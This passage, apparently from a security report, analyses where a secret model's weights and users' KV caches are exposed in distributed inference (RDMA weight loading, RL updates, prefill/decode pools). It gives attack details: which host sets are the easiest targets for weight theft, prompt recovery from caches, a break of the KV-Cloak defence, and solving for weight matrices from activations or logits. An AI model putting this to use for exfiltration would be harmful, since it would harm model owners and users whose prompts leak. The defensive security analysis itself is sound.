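1 − (8/9)^k

This comes to 69% after ten layouts and 91% after twenty. Real layouts follow demand and aren't random, so the true figure could be much lower. An intruder would also have to save each expert before the balancer replaced it.

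### Loading weights from another machine

NVIDIA notes that starting new replicas, switching to a new version and training with reinforcement learning all require moving weights around a cluster. Its ModelExpress software first looks for a machine that already has a compatible copy of the weights, which can be faster to read than storage.

R-Fork, a feature of SGLang, loads weights into a new instance from the GPUs of a running one. According to LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025), each rank of the running instance registers its weights' GPU memory for RDMA. The new instance gets the memory addresses and access keys from the running one through a web request, and each new rank then reads the matching shard directly from the other machine's GPU. For DeepSeek-R1, this cut loading from several minutes to seconds and saved about 600 GB of disk or main memory.

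R-Fork can eliminate the need to keep a complete checkpoint on a host, but it also makes the weights in GPU memory readable over the network. Any machine that obtains the keys and can reach the RDMA network could read them. LMSYS describes no check on who requests the keys, so an operator would need to restrict access to both the request port and the network. The transfer runs no computation on the source GPU, so it doesn't slow down users' requests, but a theft would hardly show up in GPU activity, although it would show up in network traffic.

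LMSYS proposes a scheduler that records which model and layout each instance has, so that new instances can find a suitable source. An intruder with access to that record could find every complete copy in the fleet.

vLLM also copies weights between running machines when it enlarges an expert-parallel unit. The existing ranks send the new ones the attention weights and other non-expert parts, and the load balancer then moves experts over. A machine that joins the unit therefore receives weights as a normal part of its setup.

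### Live updates during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, inference engines generate answers, and training software adjusts the weights according to how good those answers are. The engines then need the new weights, so a developer training a secret model repeatedly puts its latest version on serving hosts before release.

In the standard method, the training software broadcasts the whole model to every inference worker. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) explains that with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, each worker keeps an eighth of each weight matrix and discards the rest. A compromised worker could save everything it received, so an attacker would need to compromise only one host in a multi-host unit to get the whole model.

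Hao and colleagues built an alternative that sends each rank only its own part of the weights. When an engine starts, it runs its loading code on empty placeholders and records every slicing step. The training GPUs later apply the same steps to the real weights before sending them. In a test with Kimi K2, four replicas of 32 GPUs each received new weights in 7.53 seconds. The transfer moved 7.9 TB, or about 62 GB per GPU, whereas a broadcast would send each GPU the full 2 TB. They designed the method for speed, but it also limits each host to about a quarter of the model. It doesn't yet work with expert load balancing.

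In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the AI search company Perplexity report even faster updates, sending new weights for a trillion-weight model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.3 seconds. A controller first collects the name, shape and location of every weight and works out what each training GPU should send to each inference GPU. After each training step, the training GPUs write the new weights directly into the inference GPUs' memory, without involving the inference software.

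RDMA lets the owner of a memory region allow other machines to read it, write to it or both. Perplexity's method needs only write access, which by itself doesn't let the training machines read the weights on the serving machines. The training machines already have the weights, but an intruder on one of them could corrupt or replace the copies being served. R-Fork has to allow reading, which exposes the weights to theft. Disaggregated serving also opens memory to other machines to transfer the KV cache, but those regions need not contain weights.

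Updates can also create copies on the training hosts. In LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), each training rank keeps a 32 GB copy of an inference rank's shard in main memory, where it prepares the new weights before sending them. It reuses that memory for each shard in turn.

### Which processes can read the weights?

Several kinds of process on a serving host can have access to some or all of the weights:

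- Each rank can read its own shard, and the whole checkpoint if the host can reach it.
- The engine's parent process starts the ranks and normally runs under the same user account, so it can open the same files. It can also order the ranks to reload their weights or copy them to main memory. vLLM offers web commands for this in a development mode and warns operators not to expose them to users.
- Weight servers hold weights for other processes. They include the cache daemon and the separate workers that SGLang can use to load and distribute weights. A process that can open the daemon's socket may be able to get the weights from it, and LMSYS lists security hardening as future work.
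- Transfer agents, such as the software behind R-Fork, run alongside the ranks and have access to the memory they register.
- Training software can share GPUs with the inference engine. In the setup that *Efficient RL Training* describes, the trainer passes the engine handles to its weights in GPU memory, and the engine reads them there directly.
- Debugging and recovery tools can copy a process's memory. One experimental vLLM feature has a helper process, running under the same account as the engine, that tells the GPU driver to save a worker's GPU state to main memory.
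- Monitoring agents often need only temperatures and usage figures, but one that runs with administrator rights can also read files and main memory.

Most of these processes need access to do their job, so removing it makes the system slower or less convenient. Monitoring agents are the exception, since an operator can usually give them fewer rights.

### The draft model

Many operators use speculative decoding, in which a smaller draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. This is faster than generating the tokens one by one. The draft model's weights sit on the same machines and must also be kept secret.

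Developers may train a draft model for one particular main model. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) describes one made for Inkling, a 975-billion-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. A draft model has to be small to be useful, so a single host may hold all of it even when the main model is spread over several. It can also stay in memory longer, since vLLM can keep an unchanged draft model in main memory during reinforcement learning while it discards and replaces the main model's weights. Stealing the draft model alone wouldn't give a thief the main model's abilities, but a thief who had both could run the main model faster.

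## Does separating prefill from decode create more copies of the weights?

Separating prefill from decode requires at least two complete copies of the weights, one on the machines that process prompts and one on the machines that generate answers, even if the service could otherwise run on one. For larger fleets, the effect on the number of copies depends on the size of the serving units in each pool and on how many GPUs the operator saves by separating the phases.

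### Why operators separate the phases

Computing speed limits prefill and memory limits decode because the GPU reads the weights more often per token in decode. In prefill, it applies each weight it reads to hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens at once. In decode, it reads the weights again for every step, and each step produces only one token per request, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for them. *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on NVIDIA A100s. In the step that computes attention's queries, keys and values, the processors reached 93% utilisation in prefill but no more than 36% in decode. The GPU drew about the same power in both phases.

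The phases also slow each other down when they share GPUs. A prefill step often takes much longer than a decode step, so if a GPU runs both in one batch, users who are partway through an answer wait for someone else's prompt. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2024), which describes one of the first systems to separate the phases, explains that alternating between them doesn't help much, because the requests then queue for the same GPUs.

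A common remedy is to cut long prompts into chunks and add one chunk to each decode batch. This shortens the waits, but Zhong and colleagues object that it makes prefill less efficient, because each chunk must read the cached keys and values of all the chunks before it. With eight chunks, the GPU loads 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 chunks' worth of cache instead of eight.

Separate GPU pools for prefill and decode keep the two phases from interfering with each other and let the operator choose a different layout for each. *Taming the Titans* listed half a dozen such systems in April 2025, and the major open-source serving engines now support the design.

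### Why each pool needs the whole model

Prefill and decode both send tokens through all of the model's layers in the same order. Prefill needs every layer because each one has its own part of the KV cache, and decode needs every layer because the next token depends on the last layer's output. Zhong and colleagues define an instance as a set of resources that "manages exactly one complete copy of model weights", and in their system each phase has its own instances.

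A prefill machine that never had to produce a token could in principle omit the last layer's experts and the matrix that converts the final activations into token scores, because the last layer's keys and values depend only on the previous layer's output. These parts make up less than 2% of DeepSeek-V3's weights. In DistServe, the prefill machines also generate the first token of the answer, so they need all the weights.

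### Divisions that add no copy

Other ways of dividing the work give each group of machines different weights. Models that accept images usually have an encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors that the language model processes alongside the text. Some serving software, including vLLM, can run the encoder on separate machines. Those machines need only the encoder's weights, which are usually a small fraction of the total, so an intruder would find none of the language model's weights in their GPU memory.

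A service with separate pools for encoding, prefill and decode has at least two copies of the language model. The encoder machines add no further copy only if the operator keeps the rest of the checkpoint off their disks.

Another division puts attention on one group of machines and the feed-forward layers, including the experts, on another. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) mentions this as an alternative to separating prefill from decode. This division adds no complete copy of the weights because neither group has the other's. But in DeepSeek-V3, attention accounts for about 1.7% of the weights and the feed-forward layers for about 98%, so a thief would lose little by ignoring the attention machines.

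### The same GPUs in two pools

If an operator has a fixed number of GPUs and uses all of them to serve one model, separating the phases leaves the number of holders unchanged, as in the 16-GPU example. The number of complete copies is the sum over the two pools:

N_p/u_p + N_d/u_d

N_p and N_d are the numbers of GPUs in the prefill and decode pools, and u_p and u_d are the numbers of GPUs in one unit of each pool. If both pools keep the fleet's previous unit size, the total number of copies of the weights stays the same. It rises if the units get smaller and falls if they get larger.

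A fleet of 1,024 GPUs that serves DeepSeek-V4-Pro in units of 16 holds 64 copies of the weights. If the operator splits the fleet evenly between prefill and decode and uses 32-GPU units for both, the fleet holds 32 copies. If prefill uses 16-GPU units and decode uses one-host, eight-GPU units, it holds 32 + 64 = 96.

The two-copy minimum matters most for small fleets. An operator with two hosts, each with eight H200s, can run V4-Pro as a single unit across both. To separate prefill from decode, the operator must put the whole model on each host. That doubles the number of copies, and a thief needs to break into only one host instead of two.

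### The same demand with fewer GPUs

Operators separate the phases to serve more users per GPU, so it is more realistic to hold demand constant and let the number of GPUs vary. Zhong and colleagues give figures for a small model with 13 billion weights, which fits on one 80 GB A100. They required 90% of requests to meet limits on the wait for the first token and on the time per token after that. A GPU that ran both phases could handle about 1.6 requests per second, while one that ran only prefill handled 5.6 and one that ran only decode handled 10.

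Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU can therefore serve 10 requests per second. Because the model fits on one GPU, every GPU has a complete copy, and the number of GPUs, holders and copies is the same:

| Requests per second | GPUs if each runs both phases | GPUs in separate pools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |

Separating prefill from decode adds a copy of the weights only when demand is so low that one GPU could do all the work. At 10 requests per second, it cuts the number of copies by more than half.

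The example makes separation look somewhat better than it would be in practice. All the requests had 512-token prompts and 64-token answers, and the comparison was with software from around the start of 2024. A real operator also needs spare capacity in each pool, because a surge of long prompts doesn't free any decode GPUs. But Park and colleagues cite improved scaling as one reason operators adopt the design, since each pool can grow separately.

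### SGLang's test on 96 GPUs

The best-documented comparison for a large model is one LMSYS published in May 2025, using 12 hosts with eight H100s each. In the baseline, each pair of hosts served DeepSeek-V3 independently, which made six complete copies of the weights. The alternative had one copy in a prefill unit of four hosts and one in a decode unit of nine. Its throughput per host was up to 3.3 times the baseline's for prefill and 5.2 times for decode.

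At face value, matching the four prefill hosts would take up to 4 × 3.3 ≈ 13 baseline hosts, and matching the nine decode hosts would take 9 × 5.2 ≈ 47. The baseline would then need about 60 hosts with 30 complete copies of the weights to do the work of these 13 prefill and decode hosts, which hold two. The number of GPUs holding weights would fall from about 480 to 104.

These figures are a best case. The two units would need 13 hosts (four plus nine), one more than the cluster had, so LMSYS could not have run both at once. The team measured each phase alone, assuming the other pool had unlimited capacity. In production, the mix of long prompts and long answers changes from hour to hour, so one pool will often have idle machines while the other is full.

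The gains also combine several improvements, and no run in the test isolates the effect of separation:

- Load balancing raised throughput 1.49 times in prefill and 2.54 times in decode. The balancer had data that matched the test requests, which a live service would not have in advance.
- Splitting each batch in two, so that the GPUs could compute on one half while sending data for the other, added 27% to 35% in prefill.
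- Faster routines for multiplying the expert weights also contributed to the prefill gain.
- In decode, LMSYS attributes most of the gain to expert parallelism over more GPUs. Each GPU then stored fewer weights and had room for batches four times as large.

Thirteen hosts working in pairs would hold six and a half copies of the weights, against two in the separated layout. Separation would have reduced the number of copies even if it had brought no speed gain. The separated layout would have to be more than three times slower than the baseline to need as many copies.

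The cause is the size of the units, and in SGLang at the time it was difficult to increase that size without separating prefill from decode. DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for sending tokens to their experts, has one mode for long inputs and another for fast decoding. A group of GPUs couldn't use both modes while running data-parallel attention. With separate pools, each pool could use the mode that suited it. Separation thus created the second copy and also made it practical to spread both copies over more hosts.

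### DeepSeek's fleet in early 2025

In early 2025, DeepSeek published an overview of the system it uses to serve V3 and R1, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the overview. The two models have the same architecture but different weights. Over the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, Beijing time, they ran on an average of 226.75 hosts with eight H800s each, or 1,814 GPUs, all holding plaintext weights. At the daytime peak there were 278 hosts, or 2,224 GPUs. At night DeepSeek moved some hosts to research and training, so the set of GPUs holding the weights changed during the day.

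A prefill unit had four hosts and a decode unit had 18. Each unit had 288 slots for the 256 routed experts in each layer, with nine slots on each prefill GPU and two on each decode GPU. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the same layout.

DeepSeek didn't publish how many hosts were in each pool, but the number of complete copies was between about 13, if all the hosts did decode, and about 57, if all did prefill. If the same hosts had worked in pairs, as in the SGLang baseline, there would have been about 113 copies, at least twice as many.

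The traffic figures narrow the range of possible copy counts. The service processed 608 billion input tokens in the day, including those it found in its cache, and each prefill host handled about 73,700 per second, so prefill needed about 95 hosts. It generated 168 billion output tokens at about 14,800 per second per decode host, so decode needed about 131. The total of 227 is almost exactly the published average. The fleet therefore had about 24 complete copies in the prefill pool and seven in the decode pool, or 31 in all. Some were copies of V3 and the rest were copies of R1, so a thief who wanted a particular model would have had fewer to choose from.

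#### What one GPU held

Modular's *max.pipelines.architectures.deepseekV3_modulev3*, a page of documentation for the company's serving software, lists the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3. A copy of R1's configuration on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, has the same values. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million weights. The first three of the 61 layers have no experts, so one expert slot in each of the other 58 layers comes to 2.55 billion weights. The rest of the model follows from the other dimensions:

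| Part of the model | Weights (billions) | Where they sit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in 61 layers | 11.41 | Every GPU |
| Shared experts in 58 layers | 2.55 | Every GPU |
| Ordinary feed-forward layers (three) | 1.19 | Every GPU (assumed) |
| Tables that convert tokens to activations and back | 1.85 | Every GPU (assumed) |
| Routers | 0.11 | Every GPU (assumed) |
| 256 routed experts in 58 layers | 653.91 | Divided among the GPUs |
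| Total | 671.0 | |

The total matches the published size of 671 billion parameters. It leaves out an extra layer that the models can use to predict tokens further ahead, but including it would barely change the shares.

Every GPU stores the first five parts, about 17.1 billion weights, plus its own experts. A prefill GPU therefore stores 17.1 + 9 × 2.55 = 40.1 billion weights, or 6.0% of the model, and a decode GPU stores 17.1 + 2 × 2.55 = 22.2 billion, or 3.3%. DeepSeek's overview confirms this copying only for attention and the shared experts. If the GPUs instead divided the feed-forward layers and the token tables among themselves, the shares would be about 5.5% and 2.9%.

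More than three quarters of the weights on a decode GPU are also on every other GPU in the unit, so the 144 GPUs together store nearly five times as many weights as the model has.

#### How many hosts make a complete copy

The experts also determine how many hosts a thief would need. A prefill host has 8 × 9 = 72 expert slots per layer. Three hosts hold at most 216 different experts per layer, which is fewer than 256, so a thief would need all four for a complete copy.

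Each layer has 256 experts and a decode host has 16 slots per layer, so a complete copy takes at least 16 of the 18 hosts. Sixteen would be enough only if the other two held nothing but duplicates in all 58 layers. The load balancer places duplicates according to demand, so in practice a thief would almost certainly need all 18. Combining hosts from several decode units wouldn't lower the minimum, because no decode host has more than 16 experts in any layer.

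The prefill pool is therefore a much easier target, even though the decode pool probably had more machines. Both pools hold the same weights, so a thief can take them from either. Spreading decode over more hosts does not enlarge the smallest group of hosts in the fleet that holds a complete copy, as long as a prefill unit still fits on four hosts.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an earlier layout, from December 2024, with an even bigger gap. Prefill units also had four hosts, but decode units had 40. Each of the 320 GPUs in a decode unit held one expert per layer. The routed experts needed 256 of those GPUs, and the other 64 held duplicates and the shared expert. To collect all the routed experts and the shared one from a decode unit, a thief would have needed at least 257 GPUs, and so at least 33 of the 40 hosts. Within about two months, the decode unit had shrunk to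 18 hosts, but the smallest set of hosts in the fleet with a complete copy of the weights was four in both layouts.

Decode can be an easier target than prefill. It would have been for an operator who served DeepSeek-V4-Pro with LMSYS's one-host decode layout, because the prefill layouts took at least two hosts.

The technical report also describes a rebalancing method that exposes fewer experts to an intruder than a random reshuffle would. In the prefill pool, DeepSeek used recent traffic to choose which experts to duplicate, for example every ten minutes, and rearranged experts only among the GPUs of the same host to avoid extra traffic between hosts. A host's 64 original experts stayed on that host, and only its eight extra slots could bring in new ones. The new experts an intruder saw by waiting would mostly have been the busiest ones, many of them repeats. It's unclear whether DeepSeek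 still used this method by February 2025.

### One model on two vendors' hardware

Since the two phases need different things from a chip, operators can also buy different chips for them. *Taming the Titans* describes Splitwise, a 2024 system whose designers compared pools of identical and different devices. In 2026 several companies announced or launched services that combine hardware from two makers:

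| Source | Prefill | Decode | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2026), March | Amazon's Trainium chips | Cerebras CS-3 | Announced for Amazon's Bedrock cloud service |
| Talpade, November | AMD Instinct GPUs | Cerebras CS-3 | In production on Cerebras's cloud |
| NVIDIA, December | Racks of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs | Cerebras CS-3 | Due on Cerebras's cloud in 2026, with the first customer installations under way |
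| Park and colleagues | NVIDIA A100 | Tenstorrent p150a | Research system |

Cerebras makes processors the size of a silicon wafer. Each has tens of gigabytes of memory on the chip, so the weights sit next to the circuits that use them and the chip can generate tokens very quickly. These processors are less efficient with long prompts. Talpade reports that after Cerebras moved prefill to AMD GPUs for one of its public services, the service handled five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same generation speed.

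Park and colleagues found a similar advantage with much cheaper chips. The A100 was 2.52 times as fast as the Tenstorrent chip in prefill but only 1.16 times as fast in decode. A system that ran prefill on the A100 and decode on the Tenstorrent chip came within 7.88% of the performance of an all-GPU system and was up to 2.03 times as cost-efficient.

Like any efficiency gain, mixed pools can reduce the number of holders needed to meet a given demand. But they put the same weights under two makers' firmware, drivers and security features. Cerebras's service ran only on CS-3 systems before the change, and afterwards the weights were also in the memory of AMD GPUs. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, is open, so nobody had a reason to steal it. With a secret model, the operator would have had to secure a second kind of machine.

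If the two pools use hardware from different vendors, a thief needs to defeat only one vendor's hardware, because each pool has a complete copy of the weights. As a made-up example, suppose each vendor's hardware independently has a 5% chance per year of a flaw that exposes the weights. The chance that a thief gets an opening is then 5% with one vendor and 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% with two. RAND's warning about the one less secure copy therefore applies to hardware too.

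If the operator uses a trusted execution environment to protect the weights on the prefill GPUs, the decode hardware needs equivalent protection, and the owner of the weights has to be able to check both before releasing the decryption keys. Otherwise, a thief can take the weights from the unprotected pool.

The amount of hardware needed to hold one complete copy can also differ sharply between the two kinds of hardware. GPT-OSS-120B fits on a single recent data-centre GPU, so one prefill host could hold several complete copies. A wafer has less memory than such a GPU, and a copy for decode probably takes two or more wafers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 865 GB, would need at least ten wafers. Here too, the prefill machines would be the easier target.

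The software can also come from two companies. Talpade describes two options for Cerebras's partners. One is a full package with a request router, a prefill engine that uses vLLM or SGLang, Cerebras's own decode engine, and KV Portal, which moves the KV cache between the pools. The other is a decode-only kit that lets partners use their own prefill engine and routing software. Either way, two different engines load the same weights, and each can leave copies on disk and in main memory in its own way.

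In the design that NVIDIA and Cerebras announced on 1 December, Cerebras's KV Portal software runs on the NVIDIA GPUs that handle prefill, according to *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two* (Faisal, 2026). KV Portal needs access to the KV cache, but the same GPUs also hold the weights, so the operator has to make sure that KV Portal can read only the cache.

Differences between the chips create a small obstacle, but only for a thief who has part of a copy from each pool. Park and colleagues note that accelerators arrange weights and other data in memory in their own formats, so shards from the two pools would have to be converted before they could be combined.

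NVIDIA also says that operators can move GPUs between prefill for the combined system and other work as demand changes. A GPU may therefore hold a secret model's weights in the morning and run an unrelated job in the afternoon. The leftover data that Guo and Tomlinson warn about could then expose the weights.

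## What passes between machines during a request, and what does it reveal?

For every prompt, a prefill machine sends a KV cache to a decode machine. The GPUs compute this cache from the user's text and the weights, so it might reveal something about either, even though it contains no weights.

### One request, step by step

Licker and colleagues describe the sequence that Perplexity uses in production. Each machine first registers a region of GPU memory for RDMA, as R-Fork does for weights. A request then goes through six steps:

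1. A scheduler picks a prefill machine and a decode machine and forwards the request to the decode machine. Both the scheduler and the decode machine now have the prompt.
2. The decode machine reserves pages of GPU memory for the cache. It sends the prefill machine the request and the numbers of the reserved pages.
3. The prefill GPUs process the prompt layer by layer, in chunks if it is long. After each layer's attention step, the GPU raises a counter that a program on the host watches.
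4. When the counter changes, the network adapters copy that layer's new keys and values from the prefill GPU straight into the reserved pages, using RDMA writes. Both GPUs now hold that part of the cache.
5. After the last chunk, the prefill machine sends any extra data the decode machine needs for speculative decoding. This can include the last token's hidden state (the vector that one layer passes to the next) and its logits (the scores for every possible next token).
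6. The decode machine knows how many writes to expect and counts them as they arrive. When the count is complete, it starts to generate the answer.

The cache transfer is fast enough to overlap with prefill. In a test with Qwen3-235B on H200 GPUs, sending one layer's cache took 0.7 to 1.6 milliseconds, while computing the layer took 2.3 to 34.9 milliseconds, depending on prompt length.

When a request is cancelled, the decode machine can't reuse the reserved pages until the prefill machine confirms that it has stopped writing, because a late write could overwrite another user's cache.

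NVIDIA's Dynamo software does some of this in a different order. Its router sends the request to a prefill worker first, and the worker returns the details that the decode side needs to fetch the cache. With vLLM, decode waits until prefill has finished, but with SGLang it can begin while the transfer continues in the background. SGLang's prefill workers also publish their network addresses in a shared discovery service, so an intruder who can read that service learns where the prefill pool is.

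### Copies outside the GPUs

In step 4, the network adapter reads GPU memory directly. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (Ding, Nishant and colleagues, 2026) describes the slower route that older systems use. The host's processor copies the cache from the GPU to a bounce buffer, a temporary area in main memory, and the adapter sends it from there. The decode machine reverses these steps. One transfer therefore puts the cache in four memories instead of two, and an intruder who can read main memory on either host can copy it without access to the GPU.

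Some operators keep caches in main memory on purpose. In *SMARTGEN*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied rented cloud machines with little GPU memory and a 25-gigabit network. Their system moves each cache to main memory before sending it and keeps it there, so later prompts that begin with the same text can reuse it. On this network, sending the cache for 48,000 tokens took about 6.5 times as long as computing it. The system therefore sends the most important entries first, and the decode machine fetches others while generating, so the prefill machine has to keep the user's cache for longer.

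Shared KV stores such as LMCache, SGLang's HiCache and a component of Dynamo can spread saved caches over GPU memory, main memory, solid-state drives and network storage. Ding and colleagues at the chip company Marvell measured the speedup with Llama models. Loading a cache from main memory was up to 100 times as fast as recomputing it for the 405-billion-weight model. Loading from a drive was at most 9.7 times as fast, and for the smallest model it was often slower than recomputing. So operators of large models have a reason to keep users' caches on disk after requests finish.

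Some newer designs let several hosts share a pool of memory. One system, Beluga, gives 16 hosts access to 8 TB, and Marvell proposes an appliance with 32 TB. A prefill worker writes a cache to the pool once, and any decode worker can read it. This removes the transfer between machines, but a compromised host may be able to read the caches of users it never served, unless the software limits what each host can reach.

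A storage server or memory pool that contains only caches does not hold plaintext weights. It gives an intruder another place to look for users' data, but not for weights.

### How big a KV cache is

For a model with ordinary attention, the size of the cache per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with eight key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, usually at two bytes per number. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB per token. A prompt of 4,096 tokens produces a cache of 1.34 GB.

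The model's 70 billion weights take up about 140 GB at two bytes each, so about 104 such prompts send as many bytes across the network as the model contains. A prefill machine that handled one prompt per second would send that much in under two minutes.

Models with compressed caches send less per token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values in each layer to 512 numbers and adds a 64-number key that encodes position. At two bytes per number, its 61 layers need about 70 KB per token. If the entries for all 608 billion input tokens in DeepSeek's one-day figures had to reach a decode machine, the traffic averaged about 490 GB per second, equal to the size of the 671 GB model every 1.4 seconds.

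The volume of traffic between the pools is therefore a very weak indicator of weight theft, while its direction and destination are more useful. In Perplexity's sequence, almost all the data flows from prefill to decode, so a large transfer in the opposite direction, or to a machine in neither pool, would be unusual.

### Recovering a prompt from its cache

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of a user's prompt an attacker can read from an unencrypted cache. The attacker is the company that runs the service. It promises to process prompts inside a trusted execution environment, but it moves the caches outside to save protected memory. It has the caches and the model's weights but can't see what happens inside the GPU.

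They used 1,000 real chat conversations and seven models with one to eight billion weights, and tried three attacks:

- Inversion works backwards. The attacker divides out the weights to get the layer's input, then looks up which tokens produce that input. In the first layer this recovered the prompt almost perfectly for two models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B. It failed for the others and in deeper layers.
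- Collision guesses the prompt token by token. For each position, the attacker runs the model with candidate tokens and checks which one gives a cache entry that matches the stolen one. With the exact weights and some calibration on known inputs, the recovered text scored 0.98 to 1.0 for similarity in meaning on all five models tested this way, where 1 is a perfect match. Without calibration it scored 0.45 to 0.92.
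- Injection adds an instruction to repeat the previous content to the stolen cache and lets the model answer. It scored 0.58 on average, enough to reveal the general subject.

Collision is the most worrying of the three because it needs the cache of only one layer, so splitting the layers over several machines doesn't protect the prompt. The attack also takes little compute. On the one-billion-weight model, trying only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut the average time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds and kept 96% of the accuracy.

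The calibrated attack depends on having the right weights. Against a fine-tuned model, it scored 0.89 in the first layer but only 0.26 in the middle layer when it used the original model's weights. With the weights of an unrelated model, it scored below 0.1. If a model is secret, someone who records its traffic can't use this method without the weights, but if they also steal the weights, they can read every cache they have recorded.

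#### A defence and how it failed

Luo, Shao and colleagues proposed a defence called KV-Cloak. It splits the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens and multiplies each block by secret matrices. It also adds a secret marker to each block and shuffles its rows at random, with a new shuffle every time. The decode machine uses the marker to undo the changes. Sixteen rows can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, so guessing the shuffle seemed infeasible.

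KV-Cloak left the models' accuracy almost unchanged and took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with 3,021 for standard AES encryption. At those rates, the 1.34 GB Llama cache would take about 21 milliseconds instead of four seconds. Both figures come from an unoptimised prototype, and modern processors can run AES far faster using their built-in encryption instructions.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues broke KV-Cloak in *When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026). Their attacker submits a prompt that repeats one token many times. Every row in a block is then identical, so shuffling the rows changes only the marker's position. This leaves 16 possible results instead of 21 trillion, and the differences between them reveal the secret matrices. A prompt of about 2,000 tokens was enough in all 100 trials with one small model. The attacker can then decode other users' caches until the system changes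 its secrets.

Across eleven models and 3,000 real prompts, the attack recovered every token in the tested blocks, but not their order within each block. A language model used to guess the order put 29% of the tokens in the right position and reconstructed one of 602 prompts exactly. Even so, the unordered tokens were enough to identify the right password, card number or similar value among 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

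KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw. Two other defences that rely on shuffling have the same weakness, although an attacker would need a separate method to recover each one's secrets. Changing the secret matrices cut recovery to 0.4% until the attacker recalibrated.

Yi and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption, which hides the data and detects any changes to it. Their version, VeilKV, took 103 to 555 milliseconds to encrypt a cache from an eight-billion-weight model and 37 to 494 milliseconds to decrypt it, for prompts of up to 767 tokens. KV-Cloak took 32 to 33 milliseconds to encrypt and 50 to 52 milliseconds to decrypt. Much of VeilKV's extra time goes to moving the cache between the GPU and the host's processor, which does the encryption.

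### Can activations reveal the weights?

A cache on its own reveals little about the weights. Each key is the product of a layer's input and a weight matrix, and many different pairs of inputs and weights would give the same key, so a thief who sees only the key can't separate the two. The cache does reveal the number of layers and heads and the size of each head.

However, a thief who has both the inputs and the outputs of the same matrix can solve for its weights, given enough pairs. In the earlier 4×4 example, the input (1, 2, 1, 3) gave the output (8, 11, 6, 9), which provides four equations for 16 unknown weights. Four inputs, none of which is a combination of the others, give 16 equations and determine the whole matrix. In general, a matrix with d rows needs d such inputs. Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states have 8,192 numbers, so a few long prompts could provide enough equations for one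 of its matrices, apart from rounding errors.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for whole networks, using simple multi-layer networks with a reversible activation function, the non-linear step between matrices. If an observer records the output of every layer, slightly more inputs than the width of the widest layer are enough to determine all the weights. The observer reverses the activation function and solves the linear equations for each layer in turn. If the observer sees only the final outputs, the paper's general theorem requires about twice as many inputs as the network has weights. For ten layers of width 1,000, that means about 20 million inputs instead of 1,001. A related result for stacks of attention layers leaves out the feed-forward layers and normalisation that real language models also have.

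#### The output layer

Perplexity's system can send both the hidden state and the logits of a prompt's last token. The model computes the logits by multiplying the final hidden state by its output matrix. If the system sends that same hidden state, an eavesdropper on the link gets one matching input and output of the matrix from each request. For DeepSeek-V3, whose hidden states have 7,168 numbers, somewhat more than 7,168 requests would be enough to work out the output matrix. The matrix contains about 930 million weights, or 0.14% of the model.

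An outsider can learn part of this from the logits alone. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed this with commercial models, using only their public interfaces. If a model computes 100,000 logits from a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, every set of logits is a combination of the same 2,048 patterns. After slightly more than 2,048 different prompts, each new set is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals the size of the hidden state. The same calculation gives the output matrix, but multiplied by an unknown square matrix that the attacker can't remove.

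Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models in this form for less than $20. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its output matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains why the attack stops at the last layer. It shows that the attacker can determine the unknown square matrix only up to a rotation. Most of the weights in the layer below can change without affecting the outputs. In a small test model, this was true of 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix. An eavesdropper inside the data centre who sees the hidden states can also determine the rotation, which removes the remaining ambiguity in the output matrix.

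*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits slightly to hide the hidden size. But in Khilar's test, random noise as large as the logits still left the hidden size recoverable, though it made the recovered matrix much less accurate. Altering the logits only in public answers also leaves the internal copies exact. A simpler step is to avoid sending hidden states and logits together when the decode machine doesn't need both.

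#### Feed-forward blocks

Feed-forward blocks, including the experts, are harder to recover than a single matrix, because modern blocks pass the input through two matrices, multiply the results together and then apply a third. Shi and Fu recovered such blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using only inputs they chose and the resulting outputs (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026). They made small changes to the input to measure how the output curves, and compared the responses to each input and its negative.

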